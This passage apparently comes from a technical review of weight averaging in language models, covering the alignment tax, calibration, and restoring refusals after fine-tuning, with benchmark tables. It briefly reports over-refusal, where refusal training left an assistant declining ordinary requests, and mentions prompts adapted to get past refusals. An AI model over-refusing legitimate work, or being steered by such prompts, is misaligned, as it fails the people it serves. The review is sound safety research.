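A separate experiment partly answers this concern. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which the penalty is normally part of the reward:

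r̃(x, a) = r(x, a) − η·log[π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)]

Here r is the reward for answer a to prompt x, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to that answer. A larger η penalizes drift from the original model more heavily. Lin and colleagues tried η = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values reduced forgetting, but averaging still gave a much better trade-off. They couldn't usefully go below 0.05 because the model collapsed before reaching its highest reward.

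Both distillation and the PPO penalty constrain a model's outputs but not its weights. In the video experiments of Oyama and colleagues, an output constraint preserved general ability about as well as averaging did. In the alignment experiments it did so less well than averaging, so how well it works may depend on the task or on how many different outputs the model has to preserve.

### Replaying the pre-training data

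OpenLLaMA's pre-training data is public, so Lin and colleagues could also test replay, mixing in up to four times as much pre-training text as alignment data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation.

The team suggests that the replayed sample was too small to cover everything the model could do. The alignment data had 400 million tokens, and the largest replayed sample had 1.6 billion, about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion used in pre-training. (The paper gives smaller percentages, which don't match its token counts.) If a skill depends on a rare kind of text, a sample this small may contain very little of it. Averaging doesn't require anyone to list the skills worth keeping, which helps when the earlier model has very many. Replay also needs extra computation, and most developers don't release their pre-training data.

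As expected from the paper's Proposition 5.1, averaging only the first eight of the model's 26 layers improved both reward and performance on language tasks, and fitting a separate averaging ratio to each third of the network worked better than using one ratio throughout. The GPT-4-judged gains on two larger Zephyr models also come from these layer-specific ratios, so they are not evidence for averaging with a single ratio.

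### Which model does a ratio of 0.2 favour?

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 and report that it consistently reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. They use the same formula as the one used here, (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁, and their implementation notes confirm that θ₀ is the instruction-tuned model and θ₁ is the model trained on preferences. As published, the recommended ratio therefore produces a mixture of 80% instruction-tuned model and 20% preference-trained model.

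This is hard to reconcile with the advice, because it would mean that a fifth of the weight change produces essentially all of the reward. Reward could level off early along the line, but the same paper reports that averaging, like the other methods, lowered the reward. The paper's definitions don't support reading 0.2 as the earlier model's share, though that reading would make the advice unsurprising, because the average would then be only a fifth of the way back from the fully trained model.

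The definition is explicit and the paper uses it consistently, so it has to be read literally. Anyone applying the recommendation should first measure the reward at both α = 0.2 and α = 0.8. Another averaging study gives a further reason for caution, because at α = 0.2 its 12-billion-parameter model had gained only about an eighth of the instruction-following score that alignment training added. However, the earlier model in that study had no instruction tuning.

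### Calibration as part of the tax

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) averaged the weights of pre-trained models with those of the instruct versions released by the same developers, so one model in each pair had no alignment training. The models were Google's Gemma-3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

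They tested the models on five benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has questions from 14 fields with up to ten answer choices each, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and BBH has 23 difficult reasoning tasks. MATH consists of competition problems, and the team used only the hardest level. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as writing at least 400 words. They measured calibration on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH.

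Alignment damaged calibration more than accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, four of the eight instruct models were less accurate than their pre-trained versions, by at most 2.5 points, and the other four were more accurate. But all eight were much worse calibrated. Calibration error rose from 2–7 points to 33–66 points for the Gemma and Qwen models, and from 6 to 19 points for Llama.

The cause was inflated confidence. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, while their accuracy changed little. Fine-tuned CLIP was similarly overconfident under distribution shift.

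The table shows results for Gemma-3 12B with plain linear interpolation. Scores are in per cent and calibration error is in points. The last three rows are extrapolated beyond the instruct model's weights.

| α | BBH | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error, MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.3 | 42.4 | 2.4 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| 0.2 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 12.6 | 26.4 | 26.2 |
| 0.5 | 61.7 | 44.0 | 26.6 | 46.4 | 43.3 |
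| 0.8 | 63.2 | 42.2 | 39.5 | 67.7 | 51.9 |
| 0.9 | 62.5 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 55.9 |
| 1 | 63.3 | 39.8 | 53.3 | 77.1 | 55.8 |
| 1.2 | 61.7 | 36.7 | 56.5 | 71.3 | 52.8 |
| 1.5 | 57.2 | 29.5 | 60.8 | 58.8 | 33.9 |
| 2 | 31.7 | 11.6 | 67.2 | 10.4 | 0.6 |

MMLU-Pro accuracy peaks between the parents, while calibration gets steadily worse as α rises. At α = 0.5, the averaged model recovers about half of the lost calibration, close to what a straight line between the parents' calibration errors would give, but its error is still ten times that of the pre-trained model.

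Temperature scaling, which rescales the logits, is another way to reduce overconfidence. Hu and colleagues point out that it can't improve accuracy, needs labels for each task and doesn't make a model's writing more varied. They didn't compare its calibration with that of their averaged models. Finding the best α for a task also takes labels, so averaging has a smaller advantage over temperature scaling than it first appears.

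Weight averaging also had benefits outside multiple-choice tests. NoveltyBench measures whether a model can give several different and useful answers to an open request. On this benchmark, averages of the pre-trained and instruct 12B models combined usefulness and variety better than either original model. SimBench tests whether a model can predict how a group of people's answers will be distributed. The best averaged model scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the pre-trained model and 18.2 for the instruct model. This fits the calibration findings, because a model that puts nearly all its confidence in one answer is badly suited to predicting a distribution.

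### Spherical and linear interpolation

The main results in the paper use spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

θ_α = [sin((1 − α)·ω)·θ₀ + sin(α·ω)·θ₁] / sin ω

Here ω is the angle between θ₀ and θ₁, each treated as one long vector. The sine of a small angle is almost equal to the angle in radians, so when ω is small the formula is almost the same as linear interpolation. At α = 0.5 and an angle of 10 degrees, each parent gets a weight of 0.502 instead of 0.5.

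The choice of merging method made little difference to most scores. For Gemma-3 27B at α = 0.5, MMLU-Pro accuracy was 51.9% with the spherical formula and 51.6% with the linear one. DARE-TIES, a more elaborate method that randomly drops part of the weight change, gave similar curves. The evidence from multiple-choice tests therefore applies to linear interpolation too, except for Llama, where the team ran only spherical interpolation and DARE-TIES.

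### How often the average beats both parents

Hu and colleagues report that spherical averaging of the pre-trained and instruct weights improved MMLU-Pro scores for the two largest Gemma models. The 12B model scored 44.3%, up from 39.8% for its instruct parent, and the 27B model scored 51.9%, up from 47.8%. The pre-trained parents were stronger than the instruct parents on this benchmark, and the averaged models beat them by 1.9 and 2.5 points.

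For Llama-3.1-8B, the best result is on GPQA, where the averaged model scored 33.0% at α = 0.7, compared with 31.5% for the pre-trained model and 29.1% for the instruct model. The percentages are consistent with a test of 1,192 questions, which would make the lead over the pre-trained model 18 questions. A single score on a test of that size has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and 0.7 was the best of nine values of α. The result is therefore weak evidence of a gain over both parents, though the 3.9-point lead over the instruct model is more convincing.

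Fixing α at 0.5 avoids choosing it after seeing the scores. The next table shows how many percentage points the averaged model then scored above or below the better of its two parent models. It uses linear interpolation for every model except Llama.

| Model | BBH | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −2.6 | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −1.6 | +0.5 | +1.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.0 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
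| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +1.2 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.4 | −0.2 | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.2 |

The average beat both parent models in 12 of the 21 cases, including six of the seven on MMLU-Pro. These results are closer to the mixed results of the other vision models than to CLIP's. On BBH, no value of α made Gemma-3 4B or 12B better than its instruct version.

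The gains on MMLU-Pro suggest that the two parents make different errors there, as the fourth premise requires. The study didn't test this directly, but it could have by counting the questions that only one parent answers correctly, as Wortsman and colleagues did with images. Hu and colleagues say they have no formal theory of why such gains occur.

### Larger models

PAINT lost less accuracy as models grew, and Hu and colleagues report that larger language models also benefit more from interpolation. With linear interpolation, the best MMLU-Pro gain over the instruct parent was 0.9 points for Gemma-3 4B, 4.4 for 12B and 3.8 for 27B. Larger models' scores also changed more smoothly with α, and their best α settled at around 0.4 to 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. On BBH, the gap by which the interpolated model trailed its better parent shrank with size, and the 27B model matched its better parent.

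Qwen2.5 doesn't fit the trend as well. Its best gains on MMLU-Pro were 1.2 points for the 1.5B model, 4.9 for 3B and 2.7 for 7B, so the middle size gained most. On GPQA, the 7B model gained least over its better parent. Hu and colleagues describe the Qwen results as broadly consistent with Gemma's, but they tested only three sizes per family, and the official instruct versions may differ in how they were trained as well as in size. They also didn't measure how much alignment training changed the weights, which Ilharco and colleagues proposed as the explanation in vision models.

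### The cost in instruction following and mathematics

None of the averages did better on IFEval than its instruct parent. At α = 0.5, the loss ranged from 19 points for Qwen2.5 3B to 49 for Llama. The Llama average with the best GPQA score got 28.8% on IFEval, compared with 73.0% for the instruct model. This average answers science questions slightly better but has lost most of the instruction-following ability gained from alignment training.

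CLIP met the weighted-mean condition on every test set, but Llama fell well short of it on IFEval. At α = 0.5, the averaged Llama model scored 23.7%, while choosing between its parents at random would give the weighted mean of 40.4%. At α = 0.9, it scored 39.2% against a weighted mean of 66.5%. Gemma-3 12B came closer, scoring 46.4% at α = 0.5 against a weighted mean of 48.2%.

Results on mathematical reasoning were mixed. At α = 0.5, Gemma-3 27B solved 52.5% of the MATH problems, well above the weighted mean of 44.0%. Qwen2.5 7B solved 29.0%, well below its weighted mean of 35.8%. The largest gain over the better parent was 0.6 points, for Gemma-3 4B at α = 0.9. These models had learned much of their skill at such problems during alignment training, so the pre-trained model could restore little. These scores do not support the idea that averaging helps reasoning in general, although it did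 help on some of the BBH and GPQA comparisons.

A higher α can give a useful compromise. Linear averaging of Gemma-3 27B at α = 0.8 produced a model that beat both parents on BBH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro and reduced calibration error on MMLU-Pro from 47.8 points to 31.4. It lost 3 points on IFEval and 1 on MATH. This is the study's most persuasive case for averaging an assistant, since the model mostly kept the behaviour added by alignment training. Llama showed no similar result and lost 34 points on IFEval even at α = 0.9.

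### A jump near the instruct model

Llama's large loss at α = 0.9 fits a wider pattern in which several scores change more in the last tenth of the interpolation line than in the first nine tenths. Calibration error is in points, and the other scores are in per cent. ToxiGen measures how well a model avoids toxic text, and higher scores are better.

| Model and measure | α = 0 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
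|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 7.8 | 39.2 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, calibration error on GPQA | 5.8 | 8.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU-Pro accuracy | 32.1 | 37.8 | 32.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B, ToxiGen | 43.2 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ToxiGen | 60.3 | 58.1 | 82.8 |

One possible explanation is that the behaviour learned in alignment training depends on the last part of the weight change. Another is that Hu and colleagues tested the averaged and official instruct models under different conditions. They followed the prompting settings of a public leaderboard, but they don't state whether both kinds of model received questions in the same format. Instruct models are trained with special markers around each message, and leaving these out could change their confidence and behaviour.

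The results beyond α = 1 make it more plausible that the instruct model was tested differently from the averages. For Gemma-3 12B on GPQA, calibration error was 42.3 points at α = 0.8, 47.1 at 0.9, 59.7 at 1 and 62.2 at 1.1. The increase from 0.9 to 1 is more than twice as large as the increase on either side, though calibration could change sharply there for some other reason. One could check by running the merging program at α = 1, which should reproduce the instruct model, and testing the result in the same way as the other averages.

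If the test conditions differed, part of the recovered calibration and part of the loss on IFEval and ToxiGen would come from the prompts. This would affect the main claims, but not comparisons among the averaged models.

IFEval scores were also erratic with linear averaging. Qwen2.5 7B scored 50.1% at α = 0.5, 32.7% at 0.6, 36.4% at 0.8 and 56.9% at 0.9, while its BBH accuracy stayed between 55.1% and 55.4% at all four values. Spherical averaging gave a smooth IFEval curve. Some of this variation may be noise in tests that require the model to write. At α = 0.5, the linear and spherical versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B had identical accuracy and calibration on all three multiple-choice tests, but their IFEval scores differed by almost 5 points.

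So the premise of a barrier-free path is well supported for multiple-choice accuracy but less so for written answers. Hu and colleagues cite Frankle and colleagues on linear mode connectivity to explain why averaging works. But Frankle's team didn't test the path between a pre-trained language model and its aligned version, so the scores along that path are better evidence.

### Toxicity and hazardous knowledge

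Averaging with a pre-trained model also weakens what the instruct model learned about avoiding harm. On ToxiGen, Gemma-3 12B fell from 86.4 to 58.2 at α = 0.9. By α = 0.5, it scored 43.3, almost the same as the pre-trained model's 43.2. Qwen2.5 7B lost its whole advantage over its pre-trained model at α = 0.9.

Every Qwen average scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the pre-trained model on ToxiGen, although Hu and colleagues argue that no average is less safe than that model, which anyone can already download. The differences are small, but nothing guarantees in general that an average is at least as safe as the less safe of the two models it combines. An average can outperform both models at a harmful task for the same reasons that it can at a useful one.

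A method that improves factual recall on MMLU-Pro can be expected to improve it on dangerous subjects as well. There are signs of this on WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, so a lower score is better. Gemma's parent models scored 56.2 and 56.4, while every average scored between 57.2 and 58.8. The highest-scoring Qwen average reached 62.5, compared with 60.8 for the pre-trained model. Hu and colleagues describe these scores as relatively flat, which is fair because the differences are small.

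At α = 0.9, Gemma-3 12B kept nearly all of its instruction-following score on IFEval but lost 28 of the 43 points that its instruct version had gained on ToxiGen, so IFEval alone would be misleading. Because ToxiGen covers only one kind of harm, the team recommends thorough safety tests before anyone uses an averaged model. Merging can also be used to restore safety rather than capability, and Sun and colleagues include it among the baselines for their own safety training method.

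### Beyond the instruct model

Hu and colleagues tried moving the weights of Gemma-3 12B further in the direction of alignment training, using nine values of α from 1.1 to 2, and found no benefit. Every score they measured was worse at α = 1.1 than at α = 1, including IFEval, which fell from 77.1% to 75.4%. As α increased further, performance declined slowly and then collapsed. At α = 2, the model solved 0.6% of the MATH problems and scored 11.6% on MMLU-Pro, close to guessing among ten answers.

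The experiment included no values of α between 1 and 1.1, so a small gain close to the instruct model remains possible. It also covered only one model, which its developer had already trained as far as it chose to. A model whose alignment training stopped early might have more room to improve in the same direction, and the theory doesn't rule this out. The experiment does show that raising α doesn't increase alignment indefinitely. The extra weight change damaged instruction following along with everything else.

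### Combining averaging with restricted training

Lin and colleagues treated averaging and restricted training as alternatives, but the two can be combined. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting*, using OPT-1.3b, a language model from Meta. They fine-tuned one weight matrix in each layer on about 65,000 tokens of new text. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on text resembling its pre-training data, and learning as the fall in its loss on the new kind of text.

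The paper uses two methods that block harmful weight changes during training. Adam-NSCL finds the main directions in a layer's inputs on old text and blocks weight changes along them for every unit in the layer. The paper's own method gives each unit a separate set of blocked directions, based only on the old tokens that activate it. In OPT-1.3b, a unit outputs zero for 96% of tokens on average, so most of the old text places no immediate constraint on it.

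Averaging with the original model improved the results of both methods. At zero forgetting, the restricted and averaged models had a loss on new text 0.027 to 0.043 nats lower than that of a model averaged after ordinary fine-tuning. (Lowering the loss by 0.03 nats raises the probability of the correct next token by about 3%, on a geometric average.) This improvement is small, since ordinary fine-tuning without averaging lowered the loss on new text by 0.59 nats.

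The statistical evidence is weak because each comparison uses only three random seeds. All three agreed, but a sign-flip test on three pairs can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/8. The experiment also trained the model on new text rather than on instructions or preferences. The results suggest that restricted training and averaging remove partly different kinds of damage, and alignment researchers could test this by averaging their own penalised models.

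### Which vision findings carried over

The verdicts below concern language models only. "Carried over" means that the same pattern appeared, even if only one study has tested it.

| Finding in vision | Verdict | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth path between the parents | In part | Multiple-choice accuracy mostly changes smoothly. Instruction following, toxicity and some calibration scores jump between α = 0.9 and 1, possibly because of how the models were tested. |
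| Advantage over regularisation | Carried over | On OpenLLaMA-3B, averaging gave a better trade-off than early stopping and nearly all the restricted training methods. Replay did better on reading comprehension. |
| Beating both parents | In part | At α = 0.5, this happened in 12 of 21 multiple-choice comparisons. It never happened on IFEval at any α. |
| α = 0.5 as a default | Not carried over | It often works for multiple-choice tests but costs 19 to 49 points on IFEval. |
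| Benefit of scale | In part | Gemma-3 broadly shows it on MMLU-Pro and BBH. Qwen2.5 doesn't show a steady increase. |
| Recovery of effective robustness | Untested | There is no established baseline from which to calculate it. |

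## Adding skills to language models while keeping them safe

When Hu and colleagues averaged instruct models with their pre-trained versions, the averaged models were better calibrated but also more toxic. By contrast, a developer adding a skill to an assistant starts with a model that already refuses harmful requests, and fine-tuning it on, say, medical conversations can make it more willing to answer such requests. Here θ₀ is the aligned model and θ₁ is the same model after fine-tuning on the new task, so lowering α should make the result safer. In PAINT's terms, the new skill is the patching task and refusing harmful requests is a supported task.

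Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless. *DataShield* (2026) compares models' internal activations before and after such training and reports that harmful and harmless prompts stayed clearly separable, while the models' tendency to comply grew. If that holds generally, averaging needs to restore the tendency to refuse, and the fine-tuned model can still tell which prompts are harmful.

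### Averaging a task fine-tune with its aligned parent

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) ran the main test in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They fine-tuned three aligned models on four tasks, using LoRA and three random seeds, and interpolated each fine-tuned model with the aligned model it started from. They tried α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value that performed best on held-out data for the new task, so no safety data influenced the choice.

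A classifier called WildGuard checked whether the models' responses to 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 330 from HEx-PHI were harmful. The table shows results for the two larger models. The reasoning score is accuracy on BBH, and the code score is the share of problems solved within ten attempts. The medical and tool-use scores measure similarity to reference answers, multiplied by 100. The last three columns give the percentage of harmful responses on HEx-PHI.

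| Model and task | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Averaged | Harmful, aligned | Harmful, fine-tuned | Harmful, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B, reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, medical | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, code | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, tool use | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.7 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 24.2 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 9.1 | 17.9 | 12.3 |
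| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 52.7 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 9.1 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 85.9 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tool use | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 9.4 |

Including Gemma-2 2B, the third model, the average beat both parents on the new task in 9 of 12 cases and gave fewer harmful responses than the fine-tuned model in 10. The task gains resemble those of WiSE-FT on the data used for fine-tuning. (Qwen's leap on reasoning is probably not all reasoning. Hu and colleagues measured about 55% on BBH for averages of Qwen2.5 7B, so the aligned model may have lost marks here for the format of its answers.)

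Farn and colleagues say that averaging often brings the harmful-response rate close to the aligned model's. That is fair for AdvBench, where all four averaged LLaMA models gave harmful responses less than 1% of the time. But on HEx-PHI, the same four models gave harmful responses two to five times as often as the aligned model.

Farn and colleagues also compared averaging with two forms of regularisation: dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which shrinks the LoRA weights and so pulls the model back towards its aligned parent. But with their learning rate of 10⁻⁴, even the strongest decay setting of 0.5 shrinks the weights by only 0.005% per step, or about 2.5% over 500 steps. The comparison with weight decay therefore doesn't show that averaging would beat a penalty strong enough to matter. On LLaMA reasoning, the weight-decay model gave harmful responses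 to 30.7% of the HEx-PHI prompts, compared with 12.4% after plain fine-tuning. Such weak decay seems unlikely to have caused that difference, and the rates may simply vary a lot between training runs.

### Adding skills to an assistant by merging

Two months earlier, Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Merge to Learn*, had compared ways of adding skills to an assistant. They built the assistant by training Llama 2 7B on Tülu, an open collection of instructions, after removing most of the refusals and some of the science and coding examples. They then added science, coding and refusal as new skills. The study therefore tested adding safety rather than preserving it, and none of the models had been trained on human feedback.

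They compared two kinds of merging that are easy to confuse. WiSE-FT trains the assistant θ_G further on the new data and interpolates, as usual. Task arithmetic instead trains the pre-trained model θ_pre on the new data, which gives θ_D, and adds the resulting change to the assistant:

θ = θ_G + ω·(θ_D − θ_pre)

WiSE-FT could match or beat task arithmetic on the new skills, but it lost much more general ability, even though it starts from the better assistant. Morrison and colleagues suspect that the new data were too unlike the assistant's earlier training data. When they mixed the science data with an equal amount of Tülu data, WiSE-FT improved on science and kept more of its general ability. WiSE-FT may therefore need some general instruction data mixed in with the new data to work well here.

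For skills without validation data, they set ω to the number of new training examples divided by the number of general ones, which is about 0.22 for science, 0.24 for refusal and 0.57 for coding. With these values, task arithmetic raised the science score from 27.8 to 34.8, the coding score from 37.6 to 46.7 and the safety score from 50.3 to 89.3, with no loss in average general ability.

Continued training on refusals without merging lowered the score for answering open-ended requests from 74.3 to 4.7, probably because the assistant refused ordinary requests too. The best task-arithmetic model scored 62.9.

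### Plain averaging against other defences

Plain averaging soon became a baseline for newer methods. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) compared it with four other defences on four aligned models, each fine-tuned on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on medical research questions (PubMedQA).

SafeInstruct adds safe answers to harmful prompts to the fine-tuning data. RESTA trains a separate model to be harmful and subtracts the resulting weight change. SafeLoRA uses the difference between a model's aligned and unaligned weights to define safe directions in each layer, and projects the fine-tuning changes onto them.

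SafeMERGE, the paper's own method, measures how well each layer's fine-tuning change ΔW agrees with its projection CΔW onto those directions:

ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

If a layer's ρ is below a threshold, SafeMERGE averages that layer's change with the corresponding change from a model trained on extra safety data. It leaves the other layers alone.

The table averages the paper's results over the eight combinations of model and task. The last two columns give the percentage of harmful responses on two sets of harmful prompts.

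| Model | Task accuracy | DirectHarm | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 60.7 | 12.2 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 70.3 | 23.2 | 14.3 |
| Plain averaging | 67.0 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| RESTA | 62.4 | 13.4 | 10.6 |
| SafeLoRA | 71.0 | 16.4 | 10.8 |
| SafeInstruct | 70.3 | 12.0 | 8.2 |
| SafeMERGE | 71.0 | 8.9 | 6.9 |

Plain averaging kept about 65% of the gain on the new tasks and removed 82% of the added harm on DirectHarm and 60% on HEx-PHI. Most of the lost accuracy came from two of the eight combinations. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 77.0% to 65.7% on mathematics, and Llama-2 7B fell from 72.6% to 64.5% on the medical questions. The other six lost less than 1.5 points. Farn and colleagues found that averaging usually improved the new skill, but they chose α separately for each task, while Djuhera and colleagues used 0.5 throughout.

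The meaning of that setting is unclear. The paper prints the formula as θ₁ + 0.5·θ₀, whose coefficients add up to 1.5. Scaling up a model's weights that much would probably ruin it, but the scores look normal, so the program may have rescaled the coefficients to sum to 1. The fine-tuned model's share would then be two thirds, not one half.

SafeMERGE did better than plain averaging on every measure, but its safe model was trained on up to 2,500 extra safety examples that plain averaging didn't use. This extra training is how the merged model could be safer than the original aligned model. Averaging every layer with the same safe model would show how much of the improvement comes from choosing layers. SafeInstruct also used extra safety data, and it beat plain averaging on both task accuracy and safety.

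Newer defences are mostly more selective than plain averaging. The survey in *SLDR* (2026) includes methods that restore only the neurons or weights most important for safety, and one that retrains the fine-tuned model on a single well-chosen safety example. *HyperSafe* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and generates a safety classifier for each fine-tuned model while it is in use. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) lists weight interpolation among the existing defences. Plain averaging is still attractive when a developer has the two sets of weights but no safety data.

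### Which patching results have a counterpart

In vision, Ilharco and colleagues found that patching a large CLIP model lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than a point. Language models show similarly small losses on general tests. Djuhera and colleagues found that plain averaging lowered scores by at most 1.1 points on IFEval and at most 0.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with the aligned model. Farn and colleagues found that averaging restored most of the instruction-following ability LLaMA had lost in fine-tuning.

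The results on IFEval and MMLU are less like CLIP's. Djuhera and colleagues report 16 scores for averaged models on these benchmarks, and all 16 are below the mean of the two parents' scores. Fifteen are below both parents' scores. The gaps are tiny, but their consistency suggests that averaging itself did a little damage.

Merging in a skill affects refusals differently depending on the aligned model. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged a mathematics skill into three aligned models, with α from 0.2 to 1, and tested them on 400 harmful prompts. Before merging, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 20% and 17% of the prompts. Both rates were lower after merging at every α, but Ma and colleagues attribute this apparent improvement mostly to how the judges scored prompts about copyright. Mistral 7B had weaker refusals to begin with, giving harmful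 responses to 48% of the prompts, and merging raised that rate further.

PAINT also showed that losses can build up when a model is patched for one task after another. None of these language-model studies repeated the cycle of fine-tuning and averaging over several tasks, so they do not show whether the same happens in language models. This matters because developers often fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned.

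The weakness of parallel merging does have a counterpart. Morrison and colleagues merged three separately trained skills into one assistant and compared it with an assistant retrained on all the data together:

| Model | General | Science | Coding | Safety | Answers harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 49.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Three skills merged | 51.1 | 26.6 | 45.3 | 84.0 | 93.2 |
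| Retrained on all data | 50.1 | 39.2 | 57.9 | 95.0 | 37.2 |

As in vision, merging skills in parallel protected existing abilities but was less effective than joint training at adding new ones. The science gain disappeared. Dilution, a likely cause in PAINT, can't explain this, because each skill kept the ω it had when merged alone. Merging only coding and safety lowered the science score to 18.8, so those two changes together seem to interfere with science. TIES and DARE, two merging methods designed to reduce interference, didn't solve the problem.

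Merging can also go wrong when both skills concern safety. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) combined a version of Gemma-3 1B trained to classify harmful prompts with another trained to refuse them, and reported that the refusal skill overwrote the ability to recognize harmful prompts.

The vision finding on transfer to unseen tasks partly carried over to language models. Morrison and colleagues tested science skills on nine tasks that were absent from training. The merged model chosen on validation data raised the average score from 27.9 to 38.2, improving on six tasks and getting worse on three. On one set of biomedical questions, its score fell from 44.1 to 32.6. The model was merged using task arithmetic, and none of the studies ran the same test with plain interpolation.

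The evidence on model size is mixed. Farn and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma-2 at 2 and 9 billion. Larger models generally gained more on the new tasks, and averaging reduced harm at every size. But fine-tuning damaged safety more in the smaller Qwen models and in the larger Gemma model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data without merging. Their harmfulness scores afterwards also showed no steady trend with size, at 0.300 for Llama 8B, 0.204 for Qwen 14B and 0.224 for Qwen 32B. None of these studies calculated PAINT's accuracy distance to optimal, which would show directly whether larger language models are easier to patch.

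### Why an average can hide unsafe behaviour

If patching lowers CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by one percentage point, the model misclassifies one more photograph in a hundred, which is acceptable for most uses. A similar drop in a language model's refusal rate is more serious, because people seeking harmful answers choose their own prompts and need only one that works.

HEx-PHI has 30 prompts in each of 11 categories. If a model began to answer 10 of the 30 fraud prompts and nothing else changed, its overall rate of harmful responses would rise by only about 3 percentage points, even though it now failed on a third of that category. Farn and colleagues found similarly uneven changes. Fine-tuning made LLaMA more harmful in every category, especially malware, fraud and political campaigning. Averaging helped in most categories but not in others.

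The aligned LLaMA model gave no harmful response to any of AdvBench's 520 prompts. Even so, if those prompts were a random sample of harmful requests, the model's true rate of harmful responses could be as high as about 0.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

The weighted-mean condition is also less reassuring for safety than for accuracy, because an averaged model can meet it and still be far too unsafe to use. An averaged classifier that meets the condition does at least as well as choosing between its parents at random. But if a system chose at random between a model that always refuses and one that always complies, with α = 0.5, a user who asked five times would reach the compliant model at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

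Tests with fixed prompts miss part of the risk. Ma and colleagues found that models with similarly low harmful-response rates on fixed prompts had widely different rates once the prompts were adapted to get past the models' refusals. The aligned models already had much of this weakness, so averaging back towards them can't be expected to remove it. Farn and colleagues deliberately left such attacks out of their study.

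A model with a low harmful-response rate may also refuse harmless requests. The retrained assistant in the table above scored 95.0 for safety, but it answered only 37.2% of harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones. Neither Farn and colleagues nor Djuhera and colleagues report testing for such refusals.

### How smoothly safe behaviour is lost

Several results suggest that models change gradually along the interpolation path. Farn and colleagues plotted task performance against harmful responses for each α, and the points formed smooth curves. Ma and colleagues also merged in a fine-tuned model that had stopped refusing harmful requests, and harmful responses rose steadily with α, to 61% on Qwen and 54% on Llama.

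Djuhera and colleagues' results are more favourable still. On DirectHarm, the rate of harmful responses was below the midpoint of the parents' rates in all eight combinations, so if their setting was an equal average, going halfway back to the aligned model removed more than half of the added harm. On HEx-PHI, the rate was below the midpoint in only five of the eight. In one of the other three, Qwen-2 7B tuned on medical questions, the averaged model gave harmful responses to 14.5% of prompts, more than either parent (11.5% and 13.2%). The difference is a handful of prompts and may be noise.

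Other evidence suggests that safety can change sharply with small changes in the weights. Hu and colleagues saw toxicity scores jump between α = 0.9 and 1, though differences in how they tested the models may explain this. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) studied another kind of safety correction and found that, in a deliberately hostile test, removing less than half of the correction from the weights undid its whole effect on behaviour.

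On the medical task with LLaMA, Farn and colleagues got a task score of 57.4 with linear averaging, and the model responded harmfully to 4.1% of HEx-PHI prompts. With spherical averaging, the figures were 57.9 and 24.3%. After a short LoRA run, the two formulas should give almost the same weights at any given α, so the validation data probably led to different values of α. If so, the harmful-response rate rose steeply, by a factor of about six, between two points on the path with nearly the same task score, and a developer who watched only the task score would have missed the increase.

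A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes on individual prompts. Farn and colleagues had the models always pick the most likely next word, so each model gave one fixed answer to each harmful prompt. As α rises, the answer to a given prompt can therefore switch from refusal to compliance all at once. The overall compliance rate still rises gradually if the answers to different prompts switch at different values of α. None of these studies reports where each switch happens, which would show whether the models start complying with the most dangerous prompts first.

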